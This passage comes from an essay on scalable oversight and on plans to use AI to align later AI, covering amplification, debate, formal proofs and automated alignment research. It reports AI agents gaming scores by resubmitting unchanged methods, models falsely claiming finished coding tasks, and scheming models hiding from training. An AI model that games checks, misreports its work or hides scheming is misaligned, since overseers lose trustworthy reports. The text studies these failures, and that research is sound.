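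Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons for theoretical research on worst cases. A method that works on models about as capable as people might stop working soon after models pass that level, leaving little time to find another. Today's models may be too weak to show the problem. Testing an idea on paper also takes much less time than training a model, so researchers can discard bad ideas quickly. These are good reasons for some people to do this research, but they don't show that a developer should refuse to use a method that fails only in the worst case, and the researchers never argued that.

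*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* advises anyone who has to act without a solution to combine many imperfect methods. It suggests training a variety of reporters, with different data and different penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no person would have raised is unlikely to be simulating a person. The paper also suggests pushing debate and amplification as far as possible to improve the training data. It predicts that all of this would still break down for large models that had learned to carry out their own internal search or learning.

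### What it means for a model to know something

"Latent knowledge" may also be too vague a target. Christiano admitted in *Towards formalizing universality* that he had no idea how to define knowledge, and worked with beliefs instead. The 2021 report doesn't define it formally either, but offers informal signs. A model probably knows that the diamond is gone if some feature of its computation reliably tracks the diamond's location and that feature helps the model predict the camera's view.

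In some cases, it is unclear what the AI should report. Suppose people believe flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while an AI's model of the world contains viruses, and they ask it whether there was miasma in a room where ten people fell ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues wanted the AI to say yes if the illness had the same real cause as the pattern people call miasma, and no if someone had poisoned the guests. But they didn't count a wrong answer here as a failure, because the human concept is too confused to give a clear answer. They hoped that plain questions about whether people are safe and cameras are working would be enough to keep people in control while the harder ones were worked out.

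The lack of a definition matters little in the builder-and-breaker game, because a breaker can point to an obvious failure, such as a model that predicts a fake diamond but says it is real. It matters more when someone wants to show that a method has succeeded. Cywiński and colleagues could show this only because they had put the secrets in the models themselves. A developer who finds no hidden knowledge in a new model doesn't know whether the model has none or the method missed it.

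## Using each generation of AI to align the next

If people can't tell whether a powerful new model is reporting everything it knows, they could get help from an older model they already trust. An older model that is only slightly less capable may notice things people would miss. Once it has helped make the new model trustworthy, the new model can help with the next one. Iterated amplification was an early and unusually exact version of this process, called bootstrapping. Several plans for getting AI to do alignment research rely on much the same argument.

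### The induction argument

Induction is a way of proving something about every member of a series. You show that it holds for the first member, and that whenever it holds for one member it also holds for the next. For amplification, the argument needs four premises:

1. The first system is trustworthy.
2. A person with a team of trusted assistants is more capable than the model they train, so the model always learns from something better than itself.
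3. Distillation keeps the trust, meaning that a model which learns to reproduce a trustworthy team's answers is trustworthy too.
4. Errors do not build up from round to round.

If all four hold, people can trust every model in the series, however capable the later ones become. Nobody has to supervise a system smarter than they and their assistants are together.

The first premise is easy to satisfy in the original scheme, where the person does nearly all the work at the start. It is harder to satisfy when a plan starts from a modern language model, because that model is already very capable and may have learned bad behavior in training. Developers first have to make it trustworthy by some other method.

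The second premise depends on people being able to split up hard questions, and Ought's experiments didn't settle whether they can. Besides being capable, the team has to be as trustworthy as its members, and it may not be. As in the RSA-2048 example, assistants that are nearly always right can still lead the person who combines their answers to a false conclusion.

Distillation can fail because a model may match the team on every training question and still behave differently on new ones. Irving gave 80,000 Hours a small example from Sparrow, a DeepMind project from around 2022. The model mostly answered factual questions and had become fairly good at not saying racist things. After its developers trained it on some poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote horrible racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he doesn't think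 anyone should depend on that as much as the labs do.

### Ten hand-overs

The fourth premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a developer hands over from one model to the next ten times, and each hand-over has a 95% chance of going well, though nobody has measured the real figure. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the whole chain to have a 95% chance of going well, each hand-over would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

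If failures always coincide, the chance that all ten hand-overs go well is 95%, because either all of them work or none does. Models from one developer probably have many flaws in common, since they share training data and methods, so the real figure could be well above 60%.

But shared flaws make checking less useful. Suppose a developer uses three models as checkers, and each misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they have the same blind spot, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and the second and third verdicts add no information.

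These figures also hold only if failures are permanent. Irving describes a more hopeful possibility, a "basin of attraction" in which a model that is close enough to good behaviour produces successors that are closer still. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* likewise proposes focusing on catching and fixing misalignment, even if nobody can reliably prevent it. If each hand-over spoils a sound model 5% of the time but repairs a flawed one half the time, the chance that the current model is sound settles at about 91%.

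That is a big improvement on 60%, but it depends on somebody noticing the flaw. If the flaw leads a model to hide its flaws, the repair rate could drop to zero. Even with repairs, the chance that no model in the chain was ever flawed is still 60%, which matters if one bad model can do irreversible harm.

### Plans for automating alignment research

In *alignment mvp* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that people might not need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could instead build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He called this a "minimal viable product", or MVP, the business term for the simplest version of a product that does the job. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas at once. Its answers also wouldn't have to reveal everything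 it had learned, as long as some of them were helpful.

Leike was optimistic partly because judging an alignment idea is often easier than coming up with one. People could ask a model for a million ideas and keep the best. Readers disputed this on the Alignment Forum, under the link post *a minimal viable product for alignment*. One imagined that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, so a reviewer choosing by appearance would almost never pick one that works. Another reader replied to a similar argument that it would also rule out proposals written by people. That seems right, and it suggests that we can't conclude much from counting proposals unless we also know how good the reviewers are. Leike thought people probably couldn't reject every bad proposal unaided, but he was fairly optimistic that they could with AI help.

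OpenAI turned the idea into an official project in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led a Superalignment team, which was to receive a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, but OpenAI disbanded it in 2024. Leike explained the plan to Filan (2023) in the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, align it, and leave most of the remaining research to it. He expected this system to first work out how to align "the next iteration of itself", which could then tackle the problem with more brainpower.

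The plan resembled amplification in how it divided up work, as well as in its repetition. Leike wanted to give the system small, self-contained tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to do next, and then combine the results. No part of the system would need to pursue long-term goals. This is close to factored cognition, and Filan raised the familiar objection that nobody can suggest a good next step without the big picture in mind. Leike replied that the prompt could describe the broader goals, and that a person could reward suggestions that looked good without waiting years for the outcome. He admitted that this might produce a less capable researcher than end-to-end training, but he thought this mattered less for a system that didn't have to compete with commercial products.

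In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) set a higher standard than Leike for an "alignment MVP", defining it as an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. He would automate empirical research first, because experiments help people evaluate it, and then use that research to find safer ways to automate conceptual work, which people have to evaluate by "just thinking about it".

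Carlsmith also distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe. People could keep supervising an automated researcher even if it became significantly superhuman.

In 2025, Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, did plan for hand-off, and his argument includes an explicit induction. A developer first establishes that a group of AI agents keeps itself safe as well as human overseers would. Clymer argues that if the agents manage this at one step, they will also manage it at the next, because behaving safely includes making sure that they and their successors stay safe. He also requires that the agents' flaws be no more alike than people's are, since an idea that corrupts one copy of a model may corrupt them all. He compares the agents' oversight of themselves only with human oversight, so the argument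 could succeed even if both were getting steadily worse.

Clymer gave an example in which a model that can imitate three months of a certain researcher's work helps to build one that can imitate six months, and so on up to decades. One reader objected that many copies working in parallel can't always replace one person thinking for longer, and cited Ought's experiments as evidence that the approach fails. Another asked what developers should do when they catch a model scheming, since training against the evidence may only teach it to hide its scheming better. Clymer replied that he didn't expect developers to use this particular approach. But he agreed that the main problem was preventing such deception in the earliest systems, and he hadn't yet worked out a method for doing so.

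### Answers, findings and verdicts

In amplification, a model passes on answers to questions. The person and their assistants can work through the same questions slowly, so anyone can compare their answers with the new model's. An automated alignment researcher passes on research findings, such as a claim that a certain training method makes models more honest, and eventually a verdict that the next model is safe.

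A verdict of this kind predicts how a more capable system will behave in situations that nobody has tested. No slower, trusted team already has the right answer to check it against. A mistaken finding can also do more damage than a mistaken answer, because developers may build it into the training of every later model. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automating alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

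The plans also reverse amplification's second premise, that the model learns from a team more capable than itself. Instead, the new model gets most of its capabilities from a larger or better training run, and a weaker, older model helps to align it. Enough copies of the older model, working for long enough, might make up the difference. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation give some reason for hope, because the stronger model didn't simply copy its supervisor's mistakes. But neither point provides an induction step, since a developer would have to show again at each generation that the older models were capable enough to align the new one.

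### What Anthropic's automated researchers did

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how well AI agents could research training methods for ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because it is disguised). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent surveyed earlier work, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small open model.

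The trained model was scored on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could read each other's results. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all the gains also appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Using varied benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimised for only one found no method that generalised.

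For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety worked for up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. In a fairer comparison, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

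Another experiment in the study comes closest to testing a hand-over. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

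This is good evidence that a weaker model can help fix known faults in a slightly stronger one. But the early version had already been trained on some alignment-relevant data, so the whole 65% can't be attributed to Sonnet. The score came from an automated audit of the same ten failures that Sonnet was working on. Later hand-overs in these plans would require people to rely on the older model's judgment that the new one is safe, which nobody had to do here.

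The agents in the main study also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because harder failures may appear only over days of work, and each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes.

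### Three kinds of work to automate

People chose the benchmarks, and that choice was part of the research. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classes this as conceptual research, which means working out what alignment should aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. The other two types are empirical research, which means designing and running experiments, and direct work, which means making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training. Anthropic's agents did empirical research and some direct work.

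Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be the easiest to automate, because it takes nearly the same skills as making AI more capable, which companies are automating anyway. Conceptual research lacks a clear signal of progress. He thinks that if people could automate it well, they would be "approximately done", because the automated research could then do the preparatory work for the rest. Until then, the other two kinds of research are meant to keep AI systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe.

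He also warns that people may get better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment. If so, agents that optimise for the best available measure could do worse than developers who follow their best guess about the training process. This limits how far Anthropic's approach can be extended, because its agents needed a good measure.

Direct work is the closest of the three to the induction argument. In its most developed form, a system that already cares about being aligned would guide its own further training. Cotton-Barratt finds this attractive because it uses the system's full intelligence, but admits it would be hard to know whether the system started close enough to the right values. Even if the early generations turned out well, developers would have to ask whether the old techniques still worked on each new one, since the earlier successes might have been luck.

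### How much to expect from the plan

Developers have to start with weaker models and use them to guide stronger ones. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this bootstrapping would be easy if time ran backwards, because a perfect superintelligent model could supervise the training of all its earlier versions, possibly with today's algorithms. He said "We just don't know" whether it would work when weaker models have to guide stronger ones.

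Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more favourable to the plan but thinks people still have work to do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that developers had so far faced only the easy version of the problem. People could still read what a model had done and tell whether it was bad, and misaligned models often revealed their misalignment in their written reasoning. The harder problems come with models that are smarter than their overseers, and with training on long tasks, such as running a business, that reward gathering resources and influence. Leike, now also at Anthropic, similarly described alignment as still "on easy mode" in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

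Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan", but gives four reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts. Automation is gradual, so the research may still need a lot of human work when the hard parts come up. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of them first. People who have never done this research won't know what to automate or how to tell whether it is going well. There may also not be time to leave everything to the end.

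By November 2026, there seemed to be much less time. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. In his introduction to the interview, Patel describes the hope that AIs will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Christiano's advice was more cautious. He wanted the labs to pause further algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft, partly so that they could still slow down if something went wrong.

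Rapid progress makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy, because flaws take time to repair and the next model may arrive before anyone has found them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that capabilities research has an advantage because it can ultimately measure its success by things like revenue or chip production, and can try again after a failure. Alignment research depends on human judgement and may not get a second attempt.

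*alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* goes further and calls it a bad plan regardless of the details, because it applies an untried method to a problem of unknown difficulty. This is a fair description of the last hand-overs, but Anthropic's study shows that researchers can at least test the early ones.

### Did the planners need amplification?

The general idea is much older than amplification. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine that could design even better machines, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Carlsmith's plan has a similar starting point. He notes that people don't usually imagine humans building superintelligence directly, because they expect AI to take over more and more of the work of improving AI. Alignment research might go the same way.

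Leike's 2022 post suggests training the MVP with human feedback and recursive reward modelling, and doesn't mention amplification. But he thanked Barnes, Saunders and Wu, who had all worked on debate or amplification, and in 2023 he named both among the methods for supervising work that people can't check. Amplification also had a different aim originally. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presents it as a way to specify behaviour "beyond human scale", which needn't involve AI doing research at all. In early 2021, *Bootstrapped Alignment* said its author couldn't recall anyone laying out the broader idea clearly, though it reminded one reader of something Christiano had written.

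Leike and Carlsmith could probably have reached their plans without amplification. Clymer drew on it more clearly, since he called his example of the three-month and six-month imitators iterated amplification. Amplification also made one weakness of the later plans easier to see. It requires the supervising team to be more capable than the model it trains, a condition that is easy to overlook in a general proposal for AI to improve AI.

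## Checking research, proofs and explanations written by AI

Anyone who receives a long piece of work from an AI is in a similar position to the judge in the physics debates. Suppose an AI writes a 300-page report that wrongly concludes a bridge design is safe. The report may contain a flawed step that neither the AI nor any reviewer can find, even if they doubt the conclusion. The mistake may instead be one that any engineer would notice, but on a page nobody read. Or every calculation may be correct but start from the same wrong wind speed.

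People often confuse three dangers in work written by AI: a flaw that nobody can find, a flaw that nobody looked for, and a false claim that the AI believes. Barnes and Christiano identified the first. The second is a much older problem, and debate was partly a response to it, since debate rewards an opponent for checking details that others would skip. Debate does little about the third if both debaters believe the claim. How much each danger matters depends on how much of the work people or programs can check.

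### Formal proofs

A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a program such as Lean can check. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines.

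Lean would have rejected the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles presented in June 1993, because it had a critical gap. Several mathematicians checked the proof intensively for two months before a reviewer asked a question that exposed the gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor.

A judge who spot-checks 50 of a proof's 1,000 steps will usually miss a single bad one, but the proof assistant Lean checks every step. The recipe for obfuscated arguments also fails in Lean, because it relies on asserting things that are only probably true. For example, a claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some huge number would need a proof.

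The formal statement must still match what people meant. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the one-line statement of the goal was the only Lean that people wrote during the run. If that line had covered only exponents divisible by four, Lean would have accepted a proof of that case alone, which Fermat already knew how to prove. A separate program confirmed that the line matched Mathlib's statement of the theorem.

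The thousands of intermediate theorems need much less scrutiny. The agents checked one another's statements of these theorems and caught several false ones early, which saved time. But a false statement they missed couldn't have made the final result wrong, because no agent could have proved it. An odd intermediate definition couldn't have made it wrong either, because the final statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

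People also have to trust the checking software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For one unusual input, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. This mismatch "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the security firm could also "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. However, the trick works only in proofs that rely on compiled code, and that reliance appears as an extra axiom when anyone lists the proof's assumptions. The proof by Anthropic's agents uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

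In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. This time there was no accepted human proof for comparison. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct within about a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland reports compiling it with a version of Lean that still had the string bug (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The bug made no difference because the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.

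This went quickly because mathematicians had long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says. More obscure conjectures take more care. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 open conjectures that other researchers had translated into Lean automatically. The two newest models settled 43% to 44% of a random sample, for up to $200 each. Unless somebody checks each translation, a model may correctly prove something slightly different from what the mathematician conjectured.

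In AI safety, the hard part of a proof is formally stating what to prove. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of "this model won't deceive its users", so a proof about a model could be flawless and still concern a property that has little to do with deception.

### Informal proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs for other people, and skip steps a trained reader can fill in. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five new conjectures from their own field, combinatorial optimisation. They thought a strong student could settle each one within a day. For each, they gave the model a short description and one or two relevant papers, with no hints about the solution.

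GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five problems. For one of these, it refuted Feldman and Karbasi's conjecture and proved a different bound. It failed on the other two, which both required combining ideas from different proofs. The researchers found these wrong proofs plausible and even convincing at first, and saw the deep flaws only after examining them in detail.

Even a good proof contained small lapses. In the first problem, GPT-5 used an inequality without stating or checking the condition under which it holds. It also cited a "standard mask bound", a name neither researcher recognised, though the result it drew from the bound was correct. A reader who gets used to forgiving such lapses may overlook one that can't be repaired.

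Experts who looked carefully could find the flaws in the two wrong proofs, so the proofs were not obfuscated arguments. The flaws were more like the mistake on page 212, which takes a long time to find. Feldman and Karbasi tested only one model on five problems because checking each proof took so long.

Models have become much better at mathematics since then and can now do some of the checking. On the third day of the Fermat project, one agent was relying on a claim about the denominators in a family of series, and another agent pointed out that the claim was wrong. The first agent worked through an example, agreed, and dropped its planned route, but noted that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true. The criticism worked as debate researchers had hoped, on a flaw that the critic could locate. Lean would also have caught the mistake, but only after the agent had tried to write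 out the proof.

The obvious way to resolve doubts about an informal proof is now to formalise it. Anthropic expects this to become common for AI-written results, and says it may be the only way for mathematicians to keep up with them. Formalisation doesn't always need a laboratory's budget. The Fermat proof used about six billion tokens of model output, but agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

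Formalising arguments is less useful outside mathematics. To formalise the argument about the melting ice cube, somebody would first have to write the relevant physics as axioms, and a dishonest debater could hide the mistake in those axioms.

### Findings that people have to judge

Research findings are harder to check than either kind of proof, because there may be no agreed test of whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues apply this point to plans for automating alignment research, in which people and AI agents study the next model and eventually produce an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that the model is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal).

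The paper warns that honest agents could still produce a confident, wrong assessment. This warning rests on the idea of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which the paper defines as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Proving a theorem isn't fuzzy, because experts reliably agree on whether a proof is right. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because it's hard to write down exactly what makes something a bus, but people are good at it. Deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much larger one is also fuzzy, and people may be consistently bad at it.

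Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on being corrected later, because they may learn that an assessment was wrong only after someone has deployed a dangerous model.

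People make such errors too, so the paper also has to explain why AI research would be worse. It gives several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file scheming_test.py, for example, and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
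- Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes as one another.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to rush, and the connections between results become harder to follow.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't understand at all.

Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment provides good evidence for the first reason, because the judge's approval kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The other reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how hard AI errors are to spot compared with human ones. The paper cites tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work, but Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The volume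 of research could also help, since cheap agents can repeat a study under different assumptions if someone tells them which ones to change.

### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that AI agents write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is strong. But they may all assume the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten may be unreliable.

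The effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers start out thinking the model is 50% likely to be scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose that the results are worthless if the papers' shared theory is wrong, and that after reading all ten papers the researchers should still think the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is fifty times higher. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 5%.

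Debate has trouble with this because it splits a claim into parts that together imply it. If the claim is false, at least one part must be false, and the honest debater can lead the judge to it. But in the ten-paper example, each part is a probability, and all ten probabilities can be reasonable while the total is badly wrong. A debate that follows one branch ends with the judge reading a single sound paper and approving it. Amplification has the same problem because each assistant can assess one paper correctly and still leave the person at the top to guess how the papers are connected.

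A debater who noticed the shared theory could make it the subject of the dispute, but such connections can be hard to notice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. New abilities can also create connections suddenly. If the next model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

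Prover-estimator debate does account for how likely the subclaims are to be true or false together. But its guarantee is practical only when a claim is split into very few parts, and training would still have to produce good estimates of how the papers are related. So Bowkis and colleagues seem right that no existing protocol handles this well. Their criticism comes from within debate research, since Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau are two of the paper's four authors.

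One way around the problem is to base the assessment on a few important papers, but then people have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent write a small set of new papers that captures the findings of a large collection. Another agent would try to predict the collection's conclusions from the new papers alone, and the papers would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. The set would be small enough for people to read carefully. However, if the whole collection rests on a mistaken theory, papers that repeat the mistake would score well.

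The paper traces its concern about correlated uncertainty to Christiano's 2020 proposal for learning the prior and to a 2022 follow-up by Irving and others. Debate researchers therefore helped draw attention in alignment research to the danger of a shared wrong assumption, though through related work rather than debate itself. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasters and safety engineers, who also have to combine judgements that aren't independent.

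### How well models judge research

If models had good judgement about research, they could take over some of this work. *TASTE*, a benchmark released by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, measures how often models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

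The researchers' first opinions agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion improved agreement only on judgements they reported being very confident in. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with that researcher on 77% of these pairs.

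The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than guessing.

Some of the models' mistakes were crude. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals came from the same question.

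The benchmark measures agreement with people, and people may be wrong about which proposals are good. If researchers consistently undervalue some kind of project, a model that rated those projects accurately would lose points. On LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had used little computation and no web search. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels are conference reviewers' scores for soundness, so it also treats human judgement as the standard.

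Models do far better when they can check their answers by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). The comparison between the two benchmarks is rough because they used different tasks and mostly different models, but it fits the concern that AI will improve fastest at the parts of research where success is easy to measure.

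Debate has not yet solved the problem of checking AI-written research. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) reported that debate was little or no better than a single judge at spotting planted flaws in AI safety research, and that the gain from splitting up the search was within noise. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found better results on simpler material, with debate beating the baselines on code and logic once the weak judge was capable enough. Because whoever plants a flaw knows where it is, tests with planted flaws can show whether a checker finds detectable mistakes, but not what happens when nobody could have found the mistake.

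### Explanations of a model's internals

Researchers also want to use AI to explain what happens inside other models. Suppose an AI describes the role of each of 1,000 components inside a model and concludes that none of them serves a hidden goal. One wrong description could make that conclusion false. If neither the AI nor a critic can tell which description is wrong, the explanation has the structure of an obfuscated argument.

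This is an inference from the debate research, and nobody has yet demonstrated it with a real explanation. Unlike in the physics debates, researchers can test a description by switching off a component and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, so they don't have to settle everything by argument. But they would have to run many such tests, and a description could pass on ordinary inputs and still fail on a rare one that activates the hidden goal.

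*Research agenda interpretive debate* proposes using debate for claims about a model's motivation. No authority can confirm such a claim, so the proposal treats it as justified if it survives structured attempts to refute it. Debaters would compare rival explanations, break the disagreement into smaller ones, and look for independent sources of evidence that agree. This is a sensible way to find flaws that nobody had looked for. But surviving criticism is strong evidence only if the critics would probably have found a mistake if there were one, which Barnes and Christiano's honest debaters couldn't show.

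An AI checker can miss a flaw that it shares with the model it is checking. The clearest experimental warning so far is an August study of activation oracles, described in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026). Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues started with two versions of the model OLMo-2, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines, and trained an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word.

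These fixations weren't hard to find, since an oracle with a different starting point found them. A second model helps here only if it doesn't share the first one's flaw, and developers may not know which flaws their models share. According to the study's title, the oracles "significantly underperform without a safe base model". Developers therefore need a trustworthy model before they can get a trustworthy explanation of a new one, as in any plan to use one generation of AI to align the next.

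## Deconfusion as a reason for research that is never deployed

Research on a method can be worth doing even if nobody ever uses the method, because it may help people think more clearly about the problem. Alignment researchers call this benefit deconfusion. It is an attractive defence of research on debate and amplification, but it is hard to check.

### Where the word comes from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on alignment theory long before the debate paper, used the word "deconfusion" to explain its research. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, described it as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

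His example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By the age of 20 he could think about infinity properly, although he wasn't as good a mathematician as they were, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out. So one person can do the hard work of resolving a confusion, and everyone else can learn the resulting concepts.

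MIRI needed a word for this because its results had little practical use. One result was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, such as the claim that a particular uncalculated digit of pi is a 7. Machine learning researchers didn't use it, and Soares said they weren't supposed to. He was excited because nobody could write down any such theory a few years earlier. He admitted that the evidence for this sort of progress was mostly abstract argument, with few demonstrations.

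A project can be valuable without deconfusing anyone. Basic science often adds facts about something people already understand, as when Saunders and colleagues measured how many planted flaws labellers find with a model's help. A negative result can leave people as puzzled as before. Ought's relay experiment did, because nobody could tell how much of the failure came from splitting up the work. Barnes and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments was also a negative result, but it reduced confusion by distinguishing between knowing that an argument is wrong and knowing where it is wrong.

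Field-building, which brings people and money into a subject, is also different from deconfusion. Soares said MIRI wasn't trying to do it because he thought most work motivated by AI risk already was. Debate research did a little field-building, for example when Irving hired Barnes at OpenAI, but hiring her would have been just as useful to the field if her experiments hadn't made anything clearer.

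Deconfusion is a more natural defence of MIRI's research than of debate. Soares praised Christiano for working directly on the core problems of alignment, but the 2018 papers on debate and amplification proposed training methods that their authors hoped would work. It's legitimate to value the papers now for the clarity they provided, but doing so changes the standard after seeing the results, which calls for some suspicion.

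### Four things that have to be true

To justify the research by deconfusion alone, someone has to defend four premises:

1. People were confused about something that mattered.
2. This research reduced the confusion.
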